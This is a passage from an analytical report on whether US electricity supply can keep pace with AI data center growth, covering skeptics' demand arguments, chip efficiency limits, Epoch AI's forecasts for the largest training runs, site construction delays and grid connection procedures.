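The larger risk comes after 2030. Ostrovsky notes that if AI transforms the economy, demand for computing and power could keep rising well beyond that date. In a scenario from *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026), US AI data centers would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and, at the same pace, to 500 GW in 2035. Running them would then take more electricity each year than all American customers now buy. Horton, who spent eight years in the UK government's energy department, argues that AI companies would have to start investing much more in energy infrastructure now to make that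 growth possible.

At that scale, being willing to pay more no longer secures enough power. AI developers can outbid other customers for a few percent of the grid's electricity, but they can't buy more than the grid produces. Spending might stop growing before demand gets that high. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that rate, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. If investors stop well short of that, electricity supply may catch up mainly because demand has slowed.

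## The view that demand is overstated

Some energy researchers think forecasts of AI's power needs are too high. The best known are Amory Lovins, who teaches energy efficiency at Stanford University, Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for over 20 years, and Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara. If they are right, the US could end up with too many power plants instead of too few.

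In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to Ohio manufacturers, Koomey (2026) says he thinks the usual forecasts of AI's electricity use are at the high end of the plausible range, though he doesn't offer a lower one. He expects "impressive growth" in the near term and says nobody knows what will happen after that.

### Earlier false alarms

In 1999, the *Forbes* article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" claimed that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers together used 13%, a share it said would grow to half within 10 to 20 years. Koomey and his colleagues checked the numbers and found that the internet used about 1% and all computers about 3%.

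According to Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new plants between 1997 and 2003, partly because they believed claims that computers would raise demand. Demand took a decade or two to catch up. The same gas boom also shows how fast the US can build, so it supports both sides.

Utilities have also tended to overestimate growth in general. Lovins cites a review by RMI, an energy institute he co-founded, which found that from 2006 to 2023 utilities' five-year forecasts were 8% too high on average and their ten-year forecasts 17% too high. Those are errors in total demand, so the percentage errors in growth were much larger. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Das, Koomey and Schmidt, 2025), which Nvidia funded, covers utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of US electricity. In 2023,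 they expected generation to grow 26% by 2033. If that forecast is also 17% too high, generation will grow only 8%.

The 2023 forecast looks about right so far. It implies growth of roughly 2.4% a year. Koomey's figures show that US electricity use rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after no growth from 2018 to 2023. Forecasters who kept predicting growth while demand was flat were bound to have a poor record, but that record is weak evidence that they are wrong now.

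### The flat decade

The best precedent for the skeptics is the 2010s. Electricity use by data centers had roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and the industry responded by working on efficiency. From 2010 to 2018, computing in the world's data centers grew by 550%, but Lovins reports that their electricity use rose only 6%.

Those figures imply that computing grew about 26% a year while efficiency improved about 25% a year. Demand for AI computing is growing much faster than that. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, so an efficiency gain of 25% or even 40% would offset only a small part of the growth.

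Electricity use by US data centers is no longer flat. Their share of the country's electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.7% in 2024, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, count the servers that companies buy and estimate how much power each one draws, instead of relying on requests for grid connections. They expect data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 74 GW), with a range of 521 to 843, up from 192 in 2024.

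This forecast is hard to dismiss as industry hype, since Koomey and Masanet co-wrote an earlier edition of the same report. It may still be somewhat high, because it assumes that every specialised AI chip of the kind Google and Amazon design for themselves goes to the US, although some go abroad. If 15% fewer AI chips are installed, the 2030 figure falls to 578 terawatt-hours, still three times the 2024 level.

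In *AI*, a March 2026 opinion article, Lovins and Locke argue that data centers barely show up in national totals and caused only about one-twentieth of US electricity growth in 2024. This conflicts with Lovins's 2025 paper, in which US data centers account for 29 of the 80 terawatt-hours added in 2024, or more than a third. In that paper, he gave one-twentieth as data centers' share of growth worldwide.

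### Requests for data centers that nobody will build

The skeptics have much stronger evidence that requests for grid connections overstate demand. Developers usually ask several utilities for power before they choose a site, and each utility may count the same project as future demand. Lovins adds that landowners request power so they can sell their land to a data center company, and that a request usually costs nothing.

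Utilities have reasons to accept such requests at face value. They earn a return on what they build, and Koomey notes that an outage is more dangerous for them than an unneeded plant, since customers will pay for the plant. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, also finds an "inherent bias" in data center forecasts and attributes it to how developers do business.

The table compares requests with firmer numbers. The figure for American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, comes from a former Microsoft energy executive whom Lovins quotes. The figures for AEP's Ohio utility and Georgia Power come from RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, and the national comparison from McKinsey's *Powering AI*.

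| Area | Requested | Likely or committed |
|---|---|---|
| AEP, all states | 80–90 GW | About 15 GW |
| AEP Ohio | 30 GW | 5.6 GW of new contracts |
| Georgia Power, by 2032 | Over 68 GW | About 8 GW past early technical review |
| Whole US, by 2030 | Nine times expected growth | About 120 GW of growth |

In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved rules that made developers pay study fees, prove they could finance their projects and pay a penalty for leaving early. Most of the 30 GW of requests then disappeared. The rules removed the speculative requests, but the remaining demand was still very large. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for another 12.2 GW, which McKinsey leaves out when it describes the fall as 81%. The total under contract is 17.8 GW, far above the utility's typical peak demand of 10.5 GW.

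Even data centers that get built often use less power than they requested. The Texas grid operator found that they reached only about half of their requested load and that large users connected about 220 days late. If data centers in PJM's territory also used half, the 78 GW that utilities there have promised to serve would shrink to 39 GW, close to the 36 GW of effective capacity in development. Some of the Texas sites may still be increasing their load, so the true fraction could be higher.

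Utilities don't put their whole queue into their forecasts, so the forecasts are less inflated than the queues. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up the forecasts utilities gave federal regulators. In 2022, they expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025, they expected 166 GW, about 90 GW of it from data centers. Slides published by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, compare the 90 GW with estimates of 60 to 65 GW based on chip shipments and project schedules. The utilities may therefore be overstating data center growth by around 40%.

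A 40% overestimate matters a great deal to a utility deciding whether to build a plant, but it doesn't show that power is plentiful. McKinsey discounts the queue heavily and still expects the US to fall 30 to 55 GW short in 2030. It compares 120 GW of new demand with 40 GW of spare capacity plus 100 GW of committed new plants, minus 50 to 75 GW of retirements.

Construction delays are also ambiguous evidence. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis that found work had not started on more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027. If those projects were never serious, forecasters overestimated demand. But if developers are waiting for electricity, the delays support the view that power is the binding limit.

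### Gains in chip efficiency

The skeptics also expect AI to need less electricity for each computation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the FLOP per joule of the best AI chips doubles every two years. For a wider set of chips used in AI, Epoch AI finds a gain of 26% a year, which doubles efficiency every three years. The faster rate is more relevant to frontier training because the developers with the largest clusters buy the newest chips.

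Several changes produce these gains:

- **Smaller transistors.** A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch on and off, and more of them fit on a chip.
- **Specialised circuits.** AI chips have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so many operations share the circuitry that controls them.
- **Packaging.** Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and reading a single bit from memory at about 5 picojoules. Placing memory and processors closer together reduces this cost.
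- **Lower precision.** Shorter numbers need less data movement and simpler circuits. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, while one for 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800.

Better cooling saves energy elsewhere in the building and lets engineers pack chips more tightly.

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs up to 1.4×10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip performs up to 2.1×10^12. Comparisons for the newest chips often give speed rather than energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the roughly 800,000 TPU chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. Since an H100 draws 700 watts, these TPUs are more efficient than the H100 only if they draw less than 1,750 watts each.

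Lovins claims much faster progress, with AI's technical efficiency quadrupling roughly every year, counting both hardware and software. He derives this from a 1999 prediction by the computer scientist Bill Joy that the number of AI problems solved per joule would rise a trillionfold by about 2035. Lovins estimates that a millionfold gain remained in 2025, which would take a fourfold improvement every year for ten years. But this is the pace needed to meet the prediction. His estimate also implies that efficiency had risen a millionfold since 1999, or about 1.7-fold a year.

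Lovins has some better evidence for inference. An Nvidia marketing executive said in 2024 that running certain language models had become 100,000 times more efficient in a decade, or about 3.2-fold a year. That figure covers selected models and comes from a company that sells the chips. It is also weak evidence about training, where developers keep making the task larger.

### How long the gains can last

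Ho and colleagues estimated the physical limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. A transistor has to store enough energy that random heat doesn't flip it. They estimated a minimum of 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, and assumed that a 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors. Together, these figures imply a limit of 3.3×10^14 to 1.1×10^18 operations per joule.

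Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, and some current leaks even when nothing is switching. Including these losses gives a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

A 200-fold gain takes 16 years at 40% a year, or 23 years at 26%, so the trend could last until about 2039 at the faster rate or 2046 at the slower one. These dates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues aimed to be accurate within a factor of ten, which is equivalent to about seven years of gains at the faster rate. Progress could also slow long before chips reach the limit. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't cover some designs that could go beyond the limit, such as chips that recover the energy stored in their transistors. Still, physics is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030.

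Other savings can happen only once. Lovins reports that for every 100 units of energy their servers used, large data centers used about 150 units for cooling in 2007 and 56 by 2024. AI data centers have little overhead left to cut. Smith and colleagues estimate that their PUE averaged 1.145 in 2024 and will be 1.136 in 2030. Eliminating all overhead in 2024 would have cut their power use by 13%, and chips on the 40% trend save that much in about five months.

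Lowering precision also has a limit. Developers can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four times before a single bit remains, and training may fail at precisions well above one bit.

### Why power use has risen anyway

AI developers have used more efficient chips to do more computing. Das and colleagues write that researchers "plowed all efficiency gains back" into better performance, mostly by training larger models.

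When an efficiency gain leads people to use more of something, economists call it a rebound effect. If the extra use is larger than the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Some people conclude that making AI more efficient will always raise its electricity use.

In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet say they think AI's power use is rising because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because of efficiency gains, and that it would rise even faster without those gains. The cost of electricity supports their view. If power is about 7% of the cost of running a data center, a chip that does 40% more work per joule makes computing only about 2% cheaper, which is far too little to explain the growth.

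However, efficiency is worth much more to a developer that can't get more power. It has little reason to let its power use fall when it installs better chips, because its rivals are also expanding. Lovins himself reports that Nvidia's chief executive has suggested retiring chips less than two years old and using their electricity to run newer ones.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that reportedly cost much less to train than rival models. Das and colleagues thought such innovations could substantially reduce AI's future electricity demand. But spending on computing kept growing. By late 2026, Anthropic's was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Rising revenue and other factors contributed to this growth, but cheaper training clearly didn't make the leading developers buy less computing.

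Efficiency gains would start to reduce power use, as they nearly did in the 2010s, if revenue stalled and developers could no longer pay for more computing, or if larger models stopped being worth the money. Koomey points out that companies sell AI services for much less than they cost to provide, and he doubts that larger models will keep bringing enough benefit.

If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips today, their total power use would probably still rise for several years. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same money would buy 30% more computing each year. Because chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, each year's purchases would draw about 7% less power than the last. But companies would still add many new chips and retire few old ones. If chips last five years and sales have been growing 2.5-fold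 a year, total power use would double over the next four years before it started to fall. It would fall sooner if companies cut their spending or switched off chips they already own.

### Which forecasts are in doubt

Queues of connection requests are the most doubtful measure of demand and may be several times too large. Forecasts of national demand are less inflated, though they could plausibly be off by 40% for data centers and are more uncertain after 2030. Local forecasts can be too high or too low, because a large project may move from one utility's area to another's. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, calls explosive demand growth "a local phenomenon".

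These arguments are much weaker against forecasts for the largest training sites. Analysts can identify each site and check whether construction is under way, and the record for power capacity at a single site is still doubling every ten months. Epoch AI's forecast that the largest training run will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030 already assumes that chips keep getting more efficient at about the usual rate, so those gains are not an extra reason to doubt it.

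National demand could also fall well short of the forecasts without affecting the largest training runs. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) calculates that training Grok 4 took about 0.2% of the electricity that AI used worldwide in 2025. If many other projects proved speculative, a frontier developer might get its grid connection sooner.

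The skeptics' doubts about revenue and larger models are a stronger objection to those forecasts. A developer that stopped expecting larger models to pay for themselves would have little reason to build a multi-gigawatt training site, even if electricity were plentiful.

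## How much power the largest training runs need

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training run will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The forecast depends on three growth rates, and modest changes to them shift it by several gigawatts. Epoch AI had first addressed the question a year earlier. Since the 2025 forecast, developers have opened enough very large data centers to check whether the growth is on course.

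### The 2024 estimate

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run would use 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch looked at four possible limits on this growth and estimated the largest run each would allow.

| Possible limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
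| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays inside the computation | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

(An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The last row reflects the fact that a model must finish one training step before it starts the next, and each step takes a minimum amount of time.)

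Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would probably limit the size of training runs first, followed by chips. The estimated ranges for these limits overlap so much that this order is only a best guess.

To work out how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including the rest of the site, that took 27 MW. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

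- Chips would do 28% more computation per joule each year, or about 4 times more by 2030.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the computation per joule.
- Runs would get 20% longer each year. Llama's took 72 days, and a run three times as long needs a third of the power for the same compute.

Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

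Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW.

### What one site or several could supply

The figure of 1 to 5 GW for a single site came mostly from companies' plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a campus of up to 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for a 1 GW data center existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find. Epoch AI also looked at Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centers shared about 5 GW and might share 10 GW by 2030. A single project seemed unlikely to get more power than that whole region.

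The upper figure had little evidence to support it. EPRI reported a year later that Microsoft might have pulled out of the 5 GW campus. The lower figure turned out to be an underestimate, since a single site passed 1 GW in 2026.

For several linked sites, Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could gather across the country:

1. US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW. Growing 15% a year, they would reach 90 GW by 2030.
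2. Data centers for other purposes would grow 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW. That would leave 30 GW for AI.
3. The leading company might control a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate of data centers, because the power left for AI is a small difference between two large numbers. If data centers grow 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW is left for AI and 3 GW for one run. If they grow 30% a year, those figures rise to 133 GW and 35 GW. Epoch AI considered that whole span of growth rates achievable, which explains most of the width of its 2 to 45 GW range. It added that a developer could get more power by paying for new power stations, if it planned three to five years ahead.

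AI data centers have grown faster than this calculation assumed. Growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 requires an increase of 47% a year, which would give 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. But the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the US, already have 15.7 GW of IT power. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held only 44% of the world's AI compute.

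### The 2025 forecast, step by step

The forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI uses the same reasoning as the 2024 estimate but works with yearly growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, energy efficiency by 40% and run length by 26%, power should grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, a year. This is close to the measured growth for the largest runs since 2018, a factor of 2.2 a year.

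To look ahead to 2030, the researchers chose a range for each input.

Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9), continuing the trend since 2018. The researchers argue that this trend has survived large changes in how developers build models, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also improve with more training.

Energy efficiency grows 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is roughly the average of two trends for AI chips, 26% and 40%. The higher figure adds a one-time doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years. If xAI trained much of Grok 4 in 8-bit, as its reported figures suggest, the industry has already used part of that gain.

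**Run length** grows only 10% to 20% a year, down from between 26% and 50%. Many runs already last around 100 days, and at 26% a year they would last 400 days within six years. Earlier research found that no run should exceed 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish at the same time with a better model. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep runs even shorter. At 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days in 2030.

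With each input in the middle of its range, power grows each year by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.425 × 1.15), or about 2.6. The researchers then drew many random combinations of the inputs, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. A single input could push growth outside that range. For example, if compute grew 4.9-fold a year and the other two inputs stayed in the middle, power would grow about 3.0-fold.

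The starting point is a run of about 100 MW in early 2025. The published range for 2030 corresponds to roughly four and three-quarter years of growth:

0.1 GW × 2.2^4.75 ≈ 4 GW

0.1 GW × 2.9^4.75 ≈ 16 GW

The largest training run in 2028 is forecast to need 1 to 2 GW. Anthropic expected to use a 5 GW data center for one run that year, which is more than twice the top of that range. These figures are for peak facility power.

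The researchers did not model whether anyone could supply the power. EPRI says it isn't clear that a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites, and considers the upper end of the 4 to 16 GW range less achievable. The range is therefore an estimate of how much power developers would want if scaling continued, and isn't evidence that they will get it.

### Which input matters most

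The next table varies one input at a time across the researchers' range and keeps the other two in the middle of their ranges. With all three in the middle, the largest run in 2030 needs about 9 GW.

| Input | Range per year | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 to 4.9 times | 4 to 18 GW |
| Efficiency | 52% down to 33% | 6 to 12 GW |
| Run length | 20% down to 10% | 7 to 11 GW |

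The forecast depends far more on growth in compute than on any other factor. If that growth slowed to threefold a year, the largest run in 2030 would need less than 2 GW, and several existing or planned sites could host it. Koomey's doubts about revenue and larger models therefore matter more to the forecast than any argument about chips.

Run length has a smaller effect, but it explains why the forecast is mostly above the historical trend. Training compute is the speed of the cluster multiplied by the length of the run. If compute has grown 4.2-fold a year and run length 1.26-fold, cluster speed has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Once run length grows more slowly, developers will have to increase cluster speed about 3.7-fold a year to keep compute on trend.

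Growth in training compute may slow to 3.8-fold a year if clusters keep growing 3.3-fold a year while run length grows 15%. Power would then grow about 2.4-fold a year. To account for this, Epoch AI also presents a simpler forecast that extends the past growth in power of 2.2-fold a year and ends near the bottom of the range.

### What developers have built since

Developers have published too little about their training runs since Grok 4 to test the forecast directly. Data centers are easier to measure, because satellites can photograph them and their owners need permits.

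The ten-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for IT power at a single site comes from a line fitted through six records. They run from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026, at Colossus 2 in Memphis. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months. As yearly growth, these are:

IT power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times

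Computing capacity: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times

Dividing the yearly growth factor for compute by the one for power gives 1.4, so compute per watt at the largest sites rises by about 40% a year. This agrees with the efficiency trend for leading chips.

Both growth rates are uncertain because there are few records. When Epoch AI allowed for errors in its estimates, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power and from 2.3 to 5.1 times for computing capacity. But data from individual sites show a similar gain in efficiency. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026, an improvement of around 44% a year. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, had only about 790 in October 2026, so a newer site is more efficient only if its owner installs more efficient chips.

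The largest sites have therefore grown about as fast as clusters did in the past. They don't yet appear to have reached the 3.7-fold growth needed to keep training compute on trend if run length grows more slowly, but the data are too noisy to rule it out.

The sites are also larger than the forecast requires at this point. If power demand grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from early 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 will need roughly 450 to 750 MW of facility power. Colossus 2 now has 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 GW for the whole site, assuming Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4 for companies other than the largest cloud providers. If all its chips worked on one 8-bit run for 100 days at 30% utilization, they would perform about 7.6×10^27 FLOP, 15 times the training compute of Grok 4. However, its owner SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) shares the site with Anthropic and the AI coding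 tool maker Cursor, so the capacity available for any single run could be much smaller.

The same figures can be used to check Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 6 GW. Suppose a run of 2×10^29 FLOP lasts 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, at 30% utilization in 8-bit. It would need about 18 million H100-equivalents. Supplying that much compute with the chips in Colossus 2 would take 15 GW of IT power. If efficiency improves 40% a year until the start of 2030, the IT power falls to 5.4 GW, or about 6.4 GW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2, so the estimate still looks reasonable.

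### The leading sites

Epoch AI estimates that five US sites had more than 600 MW of IT power in late November 2026. Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle, which held the record earlier that month.

| Site | User | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | First AI capacity | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | October 2025 | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
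| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | June 2025 | 1,925 MW in early 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million | September 2025 | Complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million | October 2025 | 1,022 MW in 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 0.77 million | October 2025 | – |

Facility power is roughly 20% to 40% higher than IT power, so the 824 MW of IT power reported for Abilene and the 1.2 GW campus in OpenAI's plans are for the same site.

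The largest planned site is a second Fairwater campus, in Wisconsin. Microsoft paused work on its later phases in January 2025, when an industry analyst expected the campus to reach 1.5 GW in 2027. Epoch AI now expects it to have 2.263 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028.

Construction times vary a lot. Epoch AI (2025) reported that a site can go from the first visible work on the land to being able to draw 1 GW in total in two years or less. Colossus 2 did it in under 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. Gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi powered the first 239 MW by October and 946 MW by the following June.

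New Carlisle took longer because Amazon started with bare land. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings were operating 16 months later, and the site passed 1 GW of facility power after about 25 months.

Builders started the first two buildings at Abilene in September 2024. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes thousands of people working around the clock to open them within 12 months. The whole campus took 26 months, until November 2026, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

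Prometheus is harder to date because Meta assembled it from weatherproof tents, leased data centers and buildings of its own.

These dates and sizes are estimates. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. A satellite image can show a substation, but not whether the utility has agreed to supply it at full load. The method could therefore miss a delay caused by a lack of electricity, at least until someone reports it.

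### Delays in 2026

Epoch AI had assumed that the Abilene site reached 600 MW of facility power on April 1, but Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running as of April 22. Epoch AI moved the 600 MW milestone to late May and the opening of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Those buildings appear to have opened on the revised schedule, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the increase to 824 MW on November 1.

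Epoch AI does not explain the delay. Abilene runs on both on-site gas and grid power, so late turbines or a late grid upgrade could have caused it, but so could late chip deliveries or a shortage of electricians.

The cause is clearer at New Carlisle. In June, Epoch AI expected two more buildings there to start operating that month. It later moved the date to October because the generators and cooling units around them were unfinished and would need time for testing. The delay of about four months came from equipment rather than grid power. However, the October date is based partly on a rule of thumb, and no company has confirmed it.

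Meta's Prometheus site seems to have the longest delay, though part of it comes from better information. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to have about a million H100-equivalents by October 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at 536,000, with full size projected for the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI had also corrected its figures in April, after an industry expert explained that several buildings it had counted were not for AI. Meta may have fallen behind its own schedule, or the earlier estimates may have been too high.

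Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI also dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took a 900 MW site next door with the same builder, so a lack of power in Abilene probably wasn't the main reason. Another Stargate site, in nearby Shackelford County, had no computing power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. It is due to be finished at the end of 2028 and should then have 1,400 MW of IT power.

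Equipment caused the delay at New Carlisle, the only one of these delays with a visible cause. There is no direct evidence that labor or money delayed any of the sites. Electricity remains a plausible cause at Abilene, but the evidence doesn't allow a more precise answer. At Colossus 2, cooling may become a tighter constraint than power equipment. Epoch AI expects the site to have enough power equipment for 1.5 GW of computers by early 2027, but permanent cooling for only about 1.4 GW, so SpaceXAI would need mobile coolers to run all the computers.

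Delays of two to four months are also small compared with the growth. The record typically grows by about 30% in the four months lost when a site opens that late.

### Whether growth is slowing

The sites completed so far show no clear slowdown. Extending the trend line through Epoch AI's six records to late November 2026 gives about 1,380 MW. Colossus 2 is 10% below that, well within the error of the estimates.

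In September, Epoch AI identified three sites that should set new power records in the first half of 2028: Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, an expanded New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin. Each would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a separate line to the planned sites. On that line, growth slows after 2026 to 1.5 times a year, which would double the record every 20 months.

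Epoch AI reasonably treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. The trend line for future growth is based on five planned data centers, and if past growth was at the low end of the plausible range, all five would fit a single steady trend. Developers could also still add sites. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to nearly 1 GW in 16 months, so a project that starts in early 2027 could open by mid-2028. But that would be difficult for a 4 or 5 GW site, because its owner would need to have arranged most of the power already.

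The news since September makes a slowdown somewhat more likely. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 1,676 MW in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November, now gives 2,064 MW at the end of 2029. The later date is for a larger project, so part of it may still open in 2028.

Computing capacity has a similar problem. In June, Epoch AI expected the record for capacity to return to trend around the end of 2027, because of Hyperion and a data center that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids. In October, it lowered its figure for the Cedar Rapids site's planned capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The trend implies about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, when the site was due to reach its full size.

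The largest site could still reach the low end of the 2030 forecast even if growth slowed considerably. If the largest site's power grows only 1.5-fold per year once Fairwater Wisconsin opens, it will reach about 4.4 GW of IT power at the start of 2030, or 5 to 6 GW in total. If growth continues at 2.3-fold per year from today, it will reach about 16.5 GW of IT power, or around 20 GW in total, which is more than the forecast's upper end. No site in Epoch AI's ranking of planned data centers would exceed 3 GW of facility power, so a run of 4 GW or more needs either a site that developers haven't started or several sites working together.

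## Getting a grid connection

The first 4 GW training site will have to generate its power on site or draw it through a grid connection, which is a link to the public grid that has been studied and approved. Data centers wait in one queue to take power from the grid, and power plants wait in another to supply it. The two queues have different rules and often different managers, but they affect each other because a utility can't promise power that nobody generates. News reports often quote the wait for power plants as if it applied to data centers.

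### How a data center joins

The process varies by region. The steps below apply in PJM's territory and come mainly from *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states.

1. The developer asks the local utility that owns the power lines for a connection.
2. The utility simulates how power would flow with the data center running at the hour of highest demand, and looks for lines and transformers that would overload.
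3. If it finds any, it plans upgrades, such as a new substation or a second line. PJM checks only that these local projects do no harm to the wider grid.
4. The utility recovers the cost of local upgrades from customers across its zone. If growth in several places creates a need for a regional project, PJM typically charges half the cost of a large one in proportion to each zone's demand and half according to which zones use it.
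5. The utility builds the upgrades and switches the site on.

PJM's rulebook has no study procedure written for large loads, so requirements differ from one utility to the next.

Developers could easily afford the grid upgrades. FERC cites an estimate that about 10 GW of growth in the zone that includes Northern Virginia led to $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $30 billion per gigawatt for the computing hardware. Even so, whether households should share the cost has become a political dispute.

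### How a power plant joins

A power plant's developer applies directly to PJM. PJM groups the requests into a cycle and studies them together in three rounds. After each round, developers see what the grid upgrades for their projects are likely to cost and decide whether to continue. Those that remain sign agreements, and construction can begin. Each developer pays the full cost of any upgrade needed only because of its project, and developers whose projects create the same need split the cost.

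Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of the grid connection requests they had made since 2000. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the first study, when developers learned what the grid upgrades would cost.

When a project withdraws, the grid operator may also have to restudy the projects behind it in the queue, because their earlier studies assumed that the departing project would pay for certain upgrades. Upgrade costs for one 242 MW wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Studying projects in groups reduces the problem, because one withdrawal changes the results less.

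A developer that misses one application cycle must wait for the next. FERC rejected a complaint from the nuclear company Oklo, which had said that missing PJM's current cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

### How long each takes

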